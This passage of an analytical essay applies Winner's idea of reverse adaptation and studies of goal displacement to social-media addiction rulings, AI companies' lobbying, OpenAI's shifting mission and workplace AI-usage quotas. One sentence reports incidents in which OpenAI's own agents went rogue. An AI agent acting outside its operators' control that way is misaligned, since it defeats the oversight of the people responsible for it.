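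Some of the evidence came from Meta's files. The Free Press Journal's *Meta & YouTube Found Guilty In Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) quotes one document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." According to a second document, 11-year-olds were four times as likely to return to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age was 13. These documents show that Meta wanted young users and knew some were under the minimum age, but they do not by themselves prove that managers knew the app was making children ill. The support for that claim is the jury's finding, which was not unanimous and concerned one person. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge refused to overturn the verdict, but both companies had said they would appeal.

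Compulsive use is a poor example of drift. A company adds infinite scroll to keep people scrolling, so when a child scrolls until two in the morning, the feature is doing what its designers built it to do, but too effectively. They may not have wanted that child to lose sleep, but the outcome can't have surprised them much.

The European Union tries to prevent companies from pleading ignorance by requiring the largest platforms, under its Digital Services Act, to assess the risks of their own services. This is a legally binding form of technology assessment. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken this law. According to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*, the Commission thought that TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scroll and autoplay could harm users, and that its screen-time tools were too easy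 to dismiss. TRT World's *EU asks TikTok to change 'addictive design', Snapchat next on radar* quotes a Commission spokesman as saying that 7% of children aged 12 to 15 in the EU spent four to five hours a day on the app. TikTok called the findings false. If the Commission is right, TikTok's assessment had become a formality, as technology assessments often have, but this time a regulator could threaten a fine of up to 6% of the company's yearly revenue.

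In July, the Commission made similar preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram, with possible fines of up to $12 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*). In November, it told TikTok to change its main feed because the feed risked exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The research that cast doubt on YouTube's rabbit holes does not settle this dispute, because it concerned political extremism on a different platform.

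A company can switch off autoplay for everyone at once, and a child who goes to sleep earlier as a result benefits that night. Changing a recommender may do less for people who have used it for years. When experimenters turned off the ranked feed on X, participants still followed the accounts they had begun to follow while it was on.

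## Where does the idea that means reshape ends come from?

People who complain about drift still know what they wanted, as the herders of Sevettijärvi did. Reverse adaptation is harder to notice because people's goals change, and they may end up content with a result they would once have rejected.

Sociologists had been studying something similar on a smaller scale for decades before Winner wrote. They call it goal displacement, which happens when an organisation's rules, measures or survival replace its founders' purpose. The classic studies cover a political party, government offices, a dam-building agency and a charity.

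### The classic studies of goal displacement

The German sociologist Robert Michels based *Political Parties* (1911) mainly on the German Social Democrats, the first socialist party with a million members. He had been an active member from 1902 to 1907, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024). In the extracts from his book reprinted as *Oligarchy*, he starts from the workers' need to organise, since organisation seems to be the only way to create a collective will. But a million members cannot run a party, so they employ officials. The officials acquire skills that ordinary members lack, control the party's newspapers and funds, and have salaries and positions to lose. Jacobin adds that workers who become full-time politicians typically stop being working class.

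Michels thought that such people make a party cautious, because a bold move might provoke the government into closing its offices and seizing its money. They come to treat the party's survival and growth as the aim, although workers had built it to replace capitalism. In August 1914 the party's members of parliament voted to fund the war, despite years of campaigning against militarism. They did so partly because they feared the government would ban the party, but also out of patriotism and fear of Russia, so the vote is consistent with Michels's account but doesn't prove it.

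His best-known claim, the "iron law of oligarchy", is about who rules an organisation. The encyclopaedia article *Michels, Robert* describes it as a hypothesis that organisations committed to democracy inevitably develop strong oligarchic tendencies. But a small group of entrenched leaders might still pursue a party's original goal, so evidence of oligarchy is not enough to show goal displacement.

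Robert Merton was more interested in clerks than in leaders. In his 1940 essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", which Merton (1957) reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, he asked why officials stick to rules even when this defeats the rules' purpose. His explanation has four steps:

1. An office works well only if its staff behave reliably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. Pensions, regular pay rises and promotion by seniority encourage this.
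2. The staff come to value the rules for their own sake and forget that they were meant to serve a purpose.
3. When a case comes up that the rule-makers did not foresee, the staff cannot easily adapt.
4. The habits that make the office efficient in general therefore make it inefficient in that case.

Merton adds that offices tend to instil more devotion than the work needs, much as engineers make bridges stronger than the expected load requires.

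Merton's main example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian who piloted Admiral Byrd's flight over the South Pole. Balchen applied for American citizenship in 1927 and needed five years of continuous residence. Officials ruled that he had broken it by going to Antarctica with Byrd, although he had travelled on an American ship as part of an American expedition. The naturalisation bureau said it could not count the expedition's base as American soil without interfering in international questions. Merton calls Balchen's plight pathetic, but the bureau had a point, since few people would want its clerks to decide a territorial claim. Merton took the story from a newspaper report in another writer's book. He explains how rules can become ends but gives little idea of how often they do, and he closes by calling for empirical studies.

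Philip Selznick, who had studied with Merton, did the kind of fieldwork Merton had called for in the essay. Congress had created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor region of the American South. Selznick interviewed its staff and read its files during the Second World War, and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. Private power companies opposed the agency, so it needed local supporters, and it won them partly by letting the state agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. The colleges were close to the American Farm Bureau, which mostly spoke for better-off farmers, and people sympathetic to both gained influence inside the agency.

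Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decision-making to protect itself. Co-optation led the TVA to give up some of its original aims. The farm programme did little for poor tenants and Black farmers, and the agency retreated from its policy of keeping a wide strip of land around its reservoirs in public ownership. *Power Plays*, a later reanalysis of the TVA's early history, puts more weight on conflicts within the New Deal and on ruthless domination. If that is right, some of what Selznick saw as an organisation adapting to its surroundings was one group of people defeating another, which is how Seymour Melman would have wanted to describe it.

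David Sills studied an organisation whose success threatened to leave it without a purpose. The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, a charity that President Franklin Roosevelt founded in 1938, had paid for the research behind Jonas Salk's polio vaccine. In 1955 a large trial showed that the vaccine worked. Polio would soon be rare, but the foundation still had volunteers all over the country. Sills interviewed volunteers for *The Volunteers* (1957) and found that many were attached to the organisation itself as well as to the fight against polio. He thought the foundation could take up another cause, and in 1958 it took up birth defects and arthritis.

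Winner includes the search for a new mission among his patterns of reverse adaptation, but the harm is hard to see in this case. The foundation had not neglected polio, and sick children benefited from its decision to continue. An organisation that changes its goals may have found something else worth doing.

### What Winner took from these studies

Winner's notes do not show that he used these studies, though they look like obvious sources for him. He cites Michels's book once, in a list of writers on ruling elites, and Merton once, for a study of science in seventeenth-century England. He does not cite Merton's essay on bureaucracy, and neither Selznick nor Sills appears in his notes or index. He uses other research on organisations mainly to discuss whether large organisations need central control.

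Winner relies on other writers, including Galbraith, for his account of reverse adaptation. Ellul had argued that people stop discussing their ends just when their means become most effective, because they assume everyone already knows what the ends are. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston, who studied alienated young people, thought modern society trained the problem-solving part of the personality to dominate the rest.

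Merton connected the two lines of thought by writing the foreword to the 1964 English translation of Ellul's *The Technological Society*, the edition Winner cites throughout. Mars Hill Audio sets a passage from the foreword beside Winner's definition of reverse adaptation. In it, Merton says that technique turns ends into means, so that people value what they once prized for itself only if it helps them get something else. He adds that technique turns means into ends, and that "know-how" takes on an ultimate value.

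Winner probably read this, but he doesn't cite it, and he could have met the idea in many places because it was already old. In his essay on bureaucracy, Merton traces versions of it to the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt and the sociologist Max Weber. He also mentions Harold Lasswell's remark that human beings stand out for their infinite capacity to make ends of their means.

### From an organisation to a society

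Goal displacement happens inside an organisation, and people outside it can usually still say what the organisation is for. Balchen knew that a residence rule was not meant to punish explorers. In reverse adaptation, the goals of people outside change too. In one of Winner's examples, the wish to get about becomes a wish to own a car and then a need for motorways. Standards that make sense at work also spread to the rest of life. Winner makes fun of speed-reading courses, which treat a book as information to take in as fast as possible and leave no time to stop and think.

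In Selznick's case, powerful local interests changed the TVA's goals. Winner is concerned with influence in the opposite direction, where large systems change the goals of the people around them.

The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because Merton's *Social Structure and Anomie* (1938) had already described whole groups, not just offices and their staff, in which activities that began as means become ends in themselves. He was thinking of groups that keep following customs after forgetting the reasons for them, so this was not yet a theory of technology.

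Reverse adaptation is also harder to prove. A researcher can compare what the TVA did with the law that created it, but no such document sets out what a society wants. People also change their wants for good reasons. Someone who learns to drive may want a car because she has found out how useful it is. To call this reverse adaptation, a critic would have to show that the transport system had narrowed her choices or her idea of a good journey, not just that her wants had changed.

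### When a measure becomes a target

Measurement is one way means can affect ends. Winner points out that people use one set of techniques to do a job and another to judge how well they are doing it. Each measuring technique picks up certain things and misses others, and anyone who wants a good result has to adapt to it.

In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that a statistical relationship tends to break down once a government relies on it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, where the links between the money supply, incomes and interest rates had looked dependable until officials tried to use them to set policy. Goodhart's law is better known in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Facebook comments, for example, became a worse sign of worthwhile conversation once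 the company rewarded them.

Under Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell stated in 1976, the activity being measured can also suffer. He argued that the more people use a number to make decisions about society, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana, on the Texas-Arkansas border, that paid private contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores improved. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

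The problem can arise without cheating. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the tasks compete for the employee's time, a reward for the measured ones draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between drilling pupils for a test, which the school can measure, and teaching them to think and write, which it cannot. Suppose also that pupils need both, so that

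value = √(measured hours × unmeasured hours)

| Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.6 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0 |

If the school rewards only the measured part and the teacher moves from five hours of it to nine, the measure rises by 80% while the value falls by 40%. Moving the first hour barely lowers the value, so a short trial of the scheme might look like a success. If a teacher had been spending only two hours on the measured work, though, a push towards an even split would raise the value from 4 to 5. The same arithmetic could apply to a company that rewards its staff for how much they use AI.

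In this example, neither kind of teaching is worth anything without some of the other. Holmström and Milgrom showed that in such cases an employer may do best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus, and they discussed the case of teachers and test scores. Their result assumes that employees will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus. If they would do very little without one, paying a bonus may be better, even though it skews their effort toward the rewarded task.

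Nobody's ends have to change in this model. The school still wants pupils to learn to write, and the teacher may think the drilling is a waste of time. The situation becomes reverse adaptation only if teachers, parents or pupils start to believe that a good education is whatever produces a high score.

### Computer-scored tests in American schools

Winner claims that something like this was happening with the College Board's entrance examinations, which American pupils took when applying to college. A computer marked them, so they could assess only what a pupil could show by filling in squares with a pencil during a four-hour session. Winner says it was not unusual for pupils in their last year of school to spend most of their time preparing for the tests. There was also concern that basic writing skills were getting worse because the tests did not measure them. He quotes a College Board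 official who told the *New York Times* in January 1976 that teachers were saying "writing won't be valued in the schools" if the Board did not require it, and that they would not ask pupils to write. Winner concludes that techniques of measurement become "purely self-fulfilling".

The official's remark contains two predictions, that teachers might stop asking for written work and that schools might stop valuing writing. Holmström and Milgrom's model can explain the first. The second would be reverse adaptation, but Winner's evidence for it is weak. He gives no figures for how pupils spent their time and relies on one official's report of what teachers expected. The teachers were worried, which suggests that they still valued writing themselves.

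According to the newspaper's headline, people proposed a writing test as the solution. The College Board eventually added a compulsory essay to its main test, the SAT, in 2005. Les Perelman, who taught writing at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, soon pointed out that longer essays got higher marks and that factual mistakes did not lower them. The Board made the essay optional in 2016 and dropped it for most pupils in 2021. While the SAT included the essay, schools had a reason to teach long, formulaic writing, but critics such as Perelman could object because they still had an idea of good writing that did not come from the test.

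## How do large systems reshape the ends they serve, and do AI developers do so?

Les Perelman could attack the SAT essay because his idea of good writing came from outside the College Board. In chapter 6 of *Autonomous Technology*, Winner asks what happens when the people who run a large system also start to influence outside standards like his.

Winner's argument begins with size. A big technical system has many parts that depend on one another, and it relies on other systems for fuel, materials, money and customers. If one of these fails, the whole system may stop, so its managers have to plan. Winner uses "planning" to mean control as well as forecasting. Knowing how much steel a factory will need next year is of little use if the supplier might not deliver it. Managers therefore try to bring the things they depend on inside the organisation or under its influence.

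Winner accepts that people build every system for a purpose, but that purpose may later get in the way of the system's growth. The people entitled to change the purpose, such as voters and customers, may also become one more source of uncertainty. Managers who already control the system's supplies then have a reason to treat the purpose as another "input" and shape it to suit the system.

A company that has ordered data centres years in advance needs chips, electricity, paying customers and laws that allow it to operate. Its managers will try to secure the chips and electricity. If Winner is right, they have the same reason to try to influence what customers want and what legislators think.

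This shows that managers have a motive for shaping ends, but not that they succeed or have no other way to cope. They could, for instance, build in smaller steps or rent computers for a few months at a time. Winner also writes as if a system could fear extinction or look for a mission. He is describing how its people and equipment behave as a whole, but individual people do the lobbying and advertising, and their reasons may be ordinary.

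Winner describes five patterns of reverse adaptation, which cover markets, regulators, missions, needs and crises. He does not claim that they are universal. Sometimes people do choose an end and then find the means, and sometimes the two processes mix. He expects the patterns to become more common as large systems take over more of life. He argues that they do not fit the tool-use model, not that they are inherently wrong.

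### Profit as a rival explanation

Companies might do all this simply to make money. Winner doesn't deny that economic forces matter, and he offers his theory as a supplement to accounts based on interest groups or class. But he thinks these forces aren't the only cause, and several of his examples are public agencies, which have no shareholders.

Winner also points to socialist revolutions. Marxists wanted to abolish classes, give workers control and end the division of labour. He thinks the governments they set up came to pursue much the same goals as any other industrial state, such as growth, employment and a strong army. If so, removing private owners did not restore the original ends. The comparison is loose, since war, poverty and dictatorship also shaped those governments.

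In principle, the two explanations predict different things when expansion stops being profitable. Owners who care only about profit should want managers to stop expanding, whereas reverse adaptation would lead the managers to find a new reason to continue. This test is hard to apply to AI because investors accept years of losses in the hope of large profits later.

Another test of Winner's account is whether new people in charge make much the same decisions, as he expects. Anthropic provides a rough test of this. Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021, partly to give safety more weight, and they too built ever larger models that needed ever more computing power. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Anthropic urged the American government to "identify and eliminate" barriers to rapid AI deployment. It also warned that a lack of energy might force developers to move abroad.

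That is roughly what Winner would predict, but the test is weak. Anthropic's founders chose to keep building frontier models, and anyone who thought building them was a mistake could have stayed out of the industry. Both companies also have investors, so the pursuit of profit might explain the similarity.

### Control over markets

Winner takes this pattern from Galbraith, who described three ways large firms escape market uncertainty. A firm can buy its supplier or the outlet for its goods. It can grow so big that smaller firms have to accept its prices. Or it can sign long contracts that fix prices and quantities. Galbraith's examples included General Motors and U.S. Steel.

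AI developers rely heavily on contracts. In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, described six planned data-centre sites for its Stargate programme. The sites would use nearly seven gigawatts of power (a large nuclear reactor produces about one) and cost over $400 billion in three years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that September that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing power from Oracle over roughly five years.

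Suppliers have also offered their customers money or shares. In September 2025 Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, announced a plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as OpenAI installed Nvidia's equipment. The following month a rival chip maker, AMD, gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to about a tenth of AMD's shares if OpenAI bought enough of its chips. OpenAI has also tried ownership, a method Galbraith described. It bought a start-up founded by the designer Jony Ive for about $6.5 billion to make its own devices, which would give it an outlet that Apple and Google do not control.

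These deals give OpenAI some control over its supplies, but much less over its customers. Someone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to a competitor in a few minutes, while someone who had just bought a General Motors car could not switch so quickly.

Profit is enough to explain the contracts, since a data centre costs billions and whoever finances it will want a customer to sign up first. OpenAI's response would be more revealing if it ended up with more computing power than people wanted. A company interested only in profit would cancel or resell the excess, while a reverse-adapted one would look for uses that nobody had asked for. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years and expected to end the year with annualised revenue above $20 billion. The commitments average $175 billion a year, so OpenAI was counting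 on a great deal of demand that did not yet exist.

### Influence over regulators

Winner thinks that by the 1970s it no longer surprised anyone when regulators served the industries they regulated. He mentions railways, oil companies and utilities, and says Standard Oil spent millions fighting laws against pollution. He thinks the best examples are public bodies such as the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways and could more or less write its own instructions.

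Economists have a simpler explanation for corporate lobbying. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) draws on Mancur Olson, who argued that a few companies with a lot at stake organise more easily than a large public whose members each have little at stake. AI companies also know far more about a fast-changing technology than the officials who oversee them. Successful lobbying would amount to reverse adaptation only if the companies changed what politicians or voters want from AI.

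The 2026 American elections suggest that it is difficult for the AI industry to steer politics with money. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections), wanted light federal regulation. Its donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It spent at least $54 million, as NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress, but many of those seats were safe. In Florida, the group spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor, and he then backed state AI rules that its donors opposed. By election day, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good.

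The AI industry also funded both sides. Public First, a rival group that wants stricter regulation, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 candidates won. Scripps News found that Anthropic had given half of the $80 million that Public First's super PAC raised. The two groups fought hardest over Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary, and he lost even though Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Brockman then dropped plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected.

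If developers all had to take the same political steps, they would not have spent so much money fighting each other. Winner could answer that both groups promote AI and disagree only about the rules, but those rules matter a lot to the people setting ends from outside. Leading the Future also has an easier job. As NDTV Profit notes, a law has to pass both houses of Congress and escape a veto, so a group that wants no law needs far fewer supporters than one that wants a law.

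California is a less clear case. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 sets up a system for independent organisations to assess the risks of AI models. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, describes the system as voluntary. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency, according to CIO Dive. Anthropic had already endorsed both bills, and Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reports that OpenAI announced its support a few hours before the signing.

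A law that companies welcome and may ignore looks like what Winner had in mind, but OpenAI endorsed both bills only after the legislature had passed them, so its endorsement cannot have shaped the text. OpenAI has also backed stronger rules elsewhere. Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI’s political strategy* (2026) reports that it supported an Illinois bill requiring developers to undergo outside audits, and that this support pleasantly surprised Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, a frequent critic of the company.

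### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

On the day Newsom signed the bills, OpenAI also asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) proposed common tests, independent assessments and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. He also wanted governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, even if models then improved more slowly. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) links the request to incidents in which OpenAI's own agents had gone rogue.

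This counts against a simple version of Winner's theory and against other predictions. A month earlier, *The Closing Window* (2026) had forecast that AI companies would lobby against restraint because their leaders believe in advanced AI and expect to gain from it personally.

OpenAI's request may be self-interested. Critics close to the White House think the large companies want rules that protect their position and raise costs for smaller competitors, according to NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models*. That explanation fits poorly with Lehane's proposal to apply the rules only to a handful of leading laboratories and exempt start-ups. A company might also prefer one national rule to fifty state ones. Politico reports that OpenAI turned to the states after the industry failed to get the federal law it wanted, hoping that matching state laws would become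 a national standard. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that Brockman was meanwhile helping to fund a super PAC that wanted federal law to override state laws.

It is also possible that OpenAI's leaders were frightened. Lehane admits that the company had declined to endorse some of the California bills, and says it reconsidered because of a recent jump in what its models could do. (NDTV says OpenAI had lobbied against some of the bills.) Lehane did not propose a point at which development should stop, so the request has required little of the company so far. OpenAI would give much better evidence of a change of mind by supporting a bill with a limit that its next model would exceed.

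The government has sometimes acted without the companies' agreement. *What Should Be Done*, an essay by a former White House adviser, describes how in June 2026 the Trump administration cut off public access to Anthropic's newest model, Fable, over security fears. OpenAI then had to limit GPT-5.6 to a small number of American companies. The adviser thought the officials had no clear standard for deciding what was safe. These decisions are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI developers controlled their regulators.

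### A search for a new mission

After NASA put men on the moon in 1969, it needed new projects. Its managers proposed a space shuttle, expeditions to other planets, colonies on asteroids and aircraft that could take off from very short runways. Winner says the real argument for each was that the country should not break up the aerospace team. He thinks something similar happened with military aircraft. The nation might not need a new bomber, but the manufacturers needed the contract and Los Angeles and Seattle depended on the manufacturers, so politicians concluded that the nation needed the bomber.

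OpenAI changed its structure and its promises before it had finished its original job, so its history better fits another of Winner's points, that an original purpose can become an obstacle to growth. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its first mission statement, which the programmer Simon Willison found in its tax filings, was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit without being constrained by a need to make money. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and to help that project instead. AGI means, roughly, AI that can match or exceed people at most kinds of work.

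Both of these commitments could have limited OpenAI's growth, and neither appears in its more recent statements of purpose. The tax form it released in November 2025 gives its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". The charter had used almost the same sentence in 2018, so the loss of the word "safely", which Fortune (2026) highlighted, is less of a change than it seems. The missing reference to money matters more. Euronews (2026) did not find the promise to stop competing in the principles that Altman published in April 2026. Omitting the promise is not quite the same as withdrawing it, but a competitor would be unwise to rely on it now.

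Those principles emphasise giving as many people as possible access to AI. This suits a company with hundreds of millions of users, but the aim is not entirely new, since the charter already warned against letting AI concentrate power.

Profit is an obvious explanation for these changes. In October 2025, OpenAI finished turning its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders. *OpenAI Reorganizes For Profit* reports that this left it free to sell shares to the public. Two months later, the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI (The Week, 2026).

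But the process began before OpenAI had any investors to satisfy. In March 2019 its nonprofit board created a company that could pay limited returns to investors, because it thought building AGI would take billions of dollars' worth of computing power. That July, when OpenAI explained its partnership with Microsoft, it said the most obvious way to pay for computing was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus" (quoted in Willison, 2026). So before OpenAI built ChatGPT, its own staff had predicted that paying for computing might change the organisation's ends.

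This is the best evidence for reverse adaptation at an AI developer, but it can also be explained in more ordinary ways. The board may have kept its original aim, decided that it needed a lot of computers and accepted what was required to get them. Staff also stood to gain from shares in the new company. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI seriously considered a cheaper way to serve the mission, such as safety research on other people's models, and why they rejected it.

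Outsiders also limited the change. Fortune (2025) reports that former employees and other charities asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to protect OpenAI's charitable purpose. After discussions with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Unlike NASA, whose managers had to persuade Congress to pay for each new project, OpenAI could raise money privately, but it could not freely rewrite its purpose.

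### The creation of needs

Winner thinks that companies influence people's needs as well as markets and governments, through advertising, product design and promotion, so that people come to want what the system can make.

Winner disagrees with critics who call such needs false. A man who says he must have an automatic garage door opener really does feel the need, and it would be silly to tell him otherwise. But Winner claims the need is not autonomous, because a large system outside the man "needed that need to be needed". He grants the objection that people's wants have always depended on what their society had to offer, but says that companies now stimulate wants far more deliberately than anyone did in the past. This is plausible, though he offers no measurements.

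Companies can encourage people to use AI by switching it on for them. Microsoft added its AI assistant, Copilot, to its home Office subscriptions and raised the price. In October 2025 Australia's competition regulator sued the company, alleging that it had told about 2.7 million subscribers to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. A cheaper plan without Copilot was available, but the regulator said customers could find it only after starting to cancel. Microsoft later apologised and offered refunds.

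Profit is enough to explain a bundled price rise. The rise is also weak evidence of what subscribers wanted, because someone who pays for Copilot to keep using Word may never open Copilot. Winner's pattern would apply only if subscribers came to feel that they needed it. A company could test this by giving the assistant to a random half of its customers for six months, then offering everyone the same choice at the same price. If the first group were much more willing to pay, exposure would have helped create the demand, although some people might simply have discovered that the assistant was useful.

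ChatGPT is strong evidence on the other side, because people sought it out. Lehane told the White House that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled from 400 million to 800 million between March and October 2025. Most of them paid nothing, so the number does not show how much they valued it, but revenue of $20 billion a year means that many people and businesses did pay. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies Winner's definition to people who hand tasks to AI, and claims that as consumers they must adapt their ends to a system they did not design. "Must" is too strong for someone who can close ChatGPT and write the email herself, but it is more accurate for an office worker whose employer has chosen the software.

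Winner would say that the 800 million people had real needs, but that those needs were not autonomous. However, hardly any need would pass his test, as he partly admits in his reply to the objection. A more useful test is how easily people can refuse, and refusing was harder for the Microsoft subscribers than for the people who typed ChatGPT's address into a browser.

### Threats and shortages

When growth slows, managers may announce a crisis that only more growth can solve. Winner says they need not lie, because they often know more about the situation than anyone else and can choose which facts to publicise. He says the Department of Defense could always find a "gap" between American and foreign weapons when Congress lost interest in new ones. The best-known was the missile gap of the late 1950s, when politicians and air force officers warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more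 long-range missiles than the United States. By late 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. Winner adds that this method works best when two rival military establishments can each point to the other.

In his 2025 letter, Lehane warned of an "electron gap" with China. He wrote that China had added 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, while the United States had added 51. He asked the government to aim to add 100 gigawatts a year, extend a manufacturing tax credit to AI data centres, and offer grants and loans to manufacturers of grid equipment. Anthropic made the same kind of argument as OpenAI. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, it told the government that authoritarian regimes were already courting American AI companies.

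Winner noticed that power companies advertised appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. He called this double reverse adaptation. In his letter, Lehane similarly reports with pride that the number of people using ChatGPT, most of them for free, has doubled, and asks for help with the shortage of electricity to run such services.

China's figures are real, unlike the missile gap, but they are selective in the way Winner describes. More than four-fifths of the new Chinese capacity was wind and solar, which produce well below their maximum output over a year, and most of the electricity goes to factories, homes and offices rather than AI.

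A company that wanted a subsidy would write much the same letter whether or not its ends had changed, so we can't tell from the letter whether profit or reverse adaptation explains it. It would help to know whether OpenAI's managers asked how much computing power the company's mission required before they asked how to get more, but only OpenAI knows how it arrived at its requirements.

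## Are organisations changing their goals to suit generative AI?

AI developers have an interest in getting people to use more AI, but most organisations that buy it do not. A law firm exists to advise clients, and it gains from its lawyers' use of a chatbot only if the advice gets better or cheaper. Yet Shoosmiths, a London-based law firm, offered its staff a £1 million bonus if together they sent a million prompts to Microsoft's Copilot in a year. The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) reports that the 1,200 staff reached the target four months early. David Jackson, the chief executive, said the firm just wanted people to use the technology and was less concerned about what they did with it.

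People often confuse three things that an organisation may do with AI. It may use AI for an old goal, such as drafting contracts faster. It may change how it measures success, for example by counting prompts. Or it may change the goal itself, as Shoosmiths would if it began choosing clients to suit what Copilot could do. Using AI for an old goal fits the tool-use model. Changing the measure or the goal to suit AI is reverse adaptation, provided managers actually judge the work by the new standard.

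Shoosmiths is a mild case of reverse adaptation. It allowed Copilot for research and emails but not for what it called "the practice of law", and its next bonus depends on training qualifications instead of the number of prompts.

### Targets for using AI

Companies often measure AI use in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes and that developers charge for. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that Salesforce has set minimum monthly spending targets. According to Hindustan Times' *Tech firms aren’t just encouraging workers to use AI. They’re enforcing It*, Accenture made senior staff's promotion depend partly on their use of its AI tools, and Google began to consider AI use in some engineers' performance reviews. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be deeply alarmed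 if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

It is hard to say how common such rules are. IT Brew's *Most companies are requiring employees to use AI* (2026) cites a survey in which 58% of 1,295 companies required at least some employees to use AI, but the survey came from AI Resume Builder, a company that sells an AI product. Meta told IT Brew that it bases performance reviews on the impact of AI tools rather than on how much people use them.

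Fortune (2026) reports that a Meta employee built a leaderboard on which colleagues competed to use the most tokens, and took it down two days after the press found out. Amazon had official leaderboards, as well as targets for most of its developers. In May 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that some of them were automating unnecessary tasks to improve their ranking. Amazon then withdrew the leaderboards, and a senior vice-president asked staff not to use AI "just for the sake of using AI".

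Other companies changed course. Uber had spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, and its chief operating officer said the link between tokens and new features "is not there yet". Microsoft, which had made AI use compulsory for developers, limited their spending and told them it was not aiming for maximum use, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’*.

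These reversals count against Winner. Managers judged people by a standard that suited the tool for a few months, but they could still see that it was a bad one. Cost helped them see this, because AI companies were switching from flat subscriptions to charging by the token. If tokens had been cheap, the leaderboards might have lasted longer. The correction was also incomplete. Amazon's replacement measure counts AI-assisted code that reaches users, according to the *Miami Herald*, so a developer who fixes a problem without AI still adds nothing to it. In November the *Washington Post* reported that some employers were requiring workers to use a set number of tokens, according to Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026).

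An anonymous systems engineer complained to the *Financial Times* that managers were pushing staff "to adapt our problems to the tool rather than the other way around". This is close to Winner's definition of reverse adaptation, though it is one person's view of one employer.

### An experiment with a lower target

Much better evidence comes from a Chinese medical-device company that changed its target partway through. Gong, Hou and colleagues (*When Less Is More*, 2026) had access to the text of every query its staff sent. The company opened an AI assistant to about 5,000 employees in March 2025, but only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The chief executive's office then ordered everyone to send at least 200 queries a month, with a warning for a first failure and a 200-yuan fine for repeated failures.

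By the end of June, 59.1% had used the assistant at least once, so the order got people to try it. But 12% of active users stopped at exactly 200 queries, and 95% sent no more than 220. Activity rose sharply at the end of each month. Exact repeats and queries unrelated to work made up 31% of all queries.

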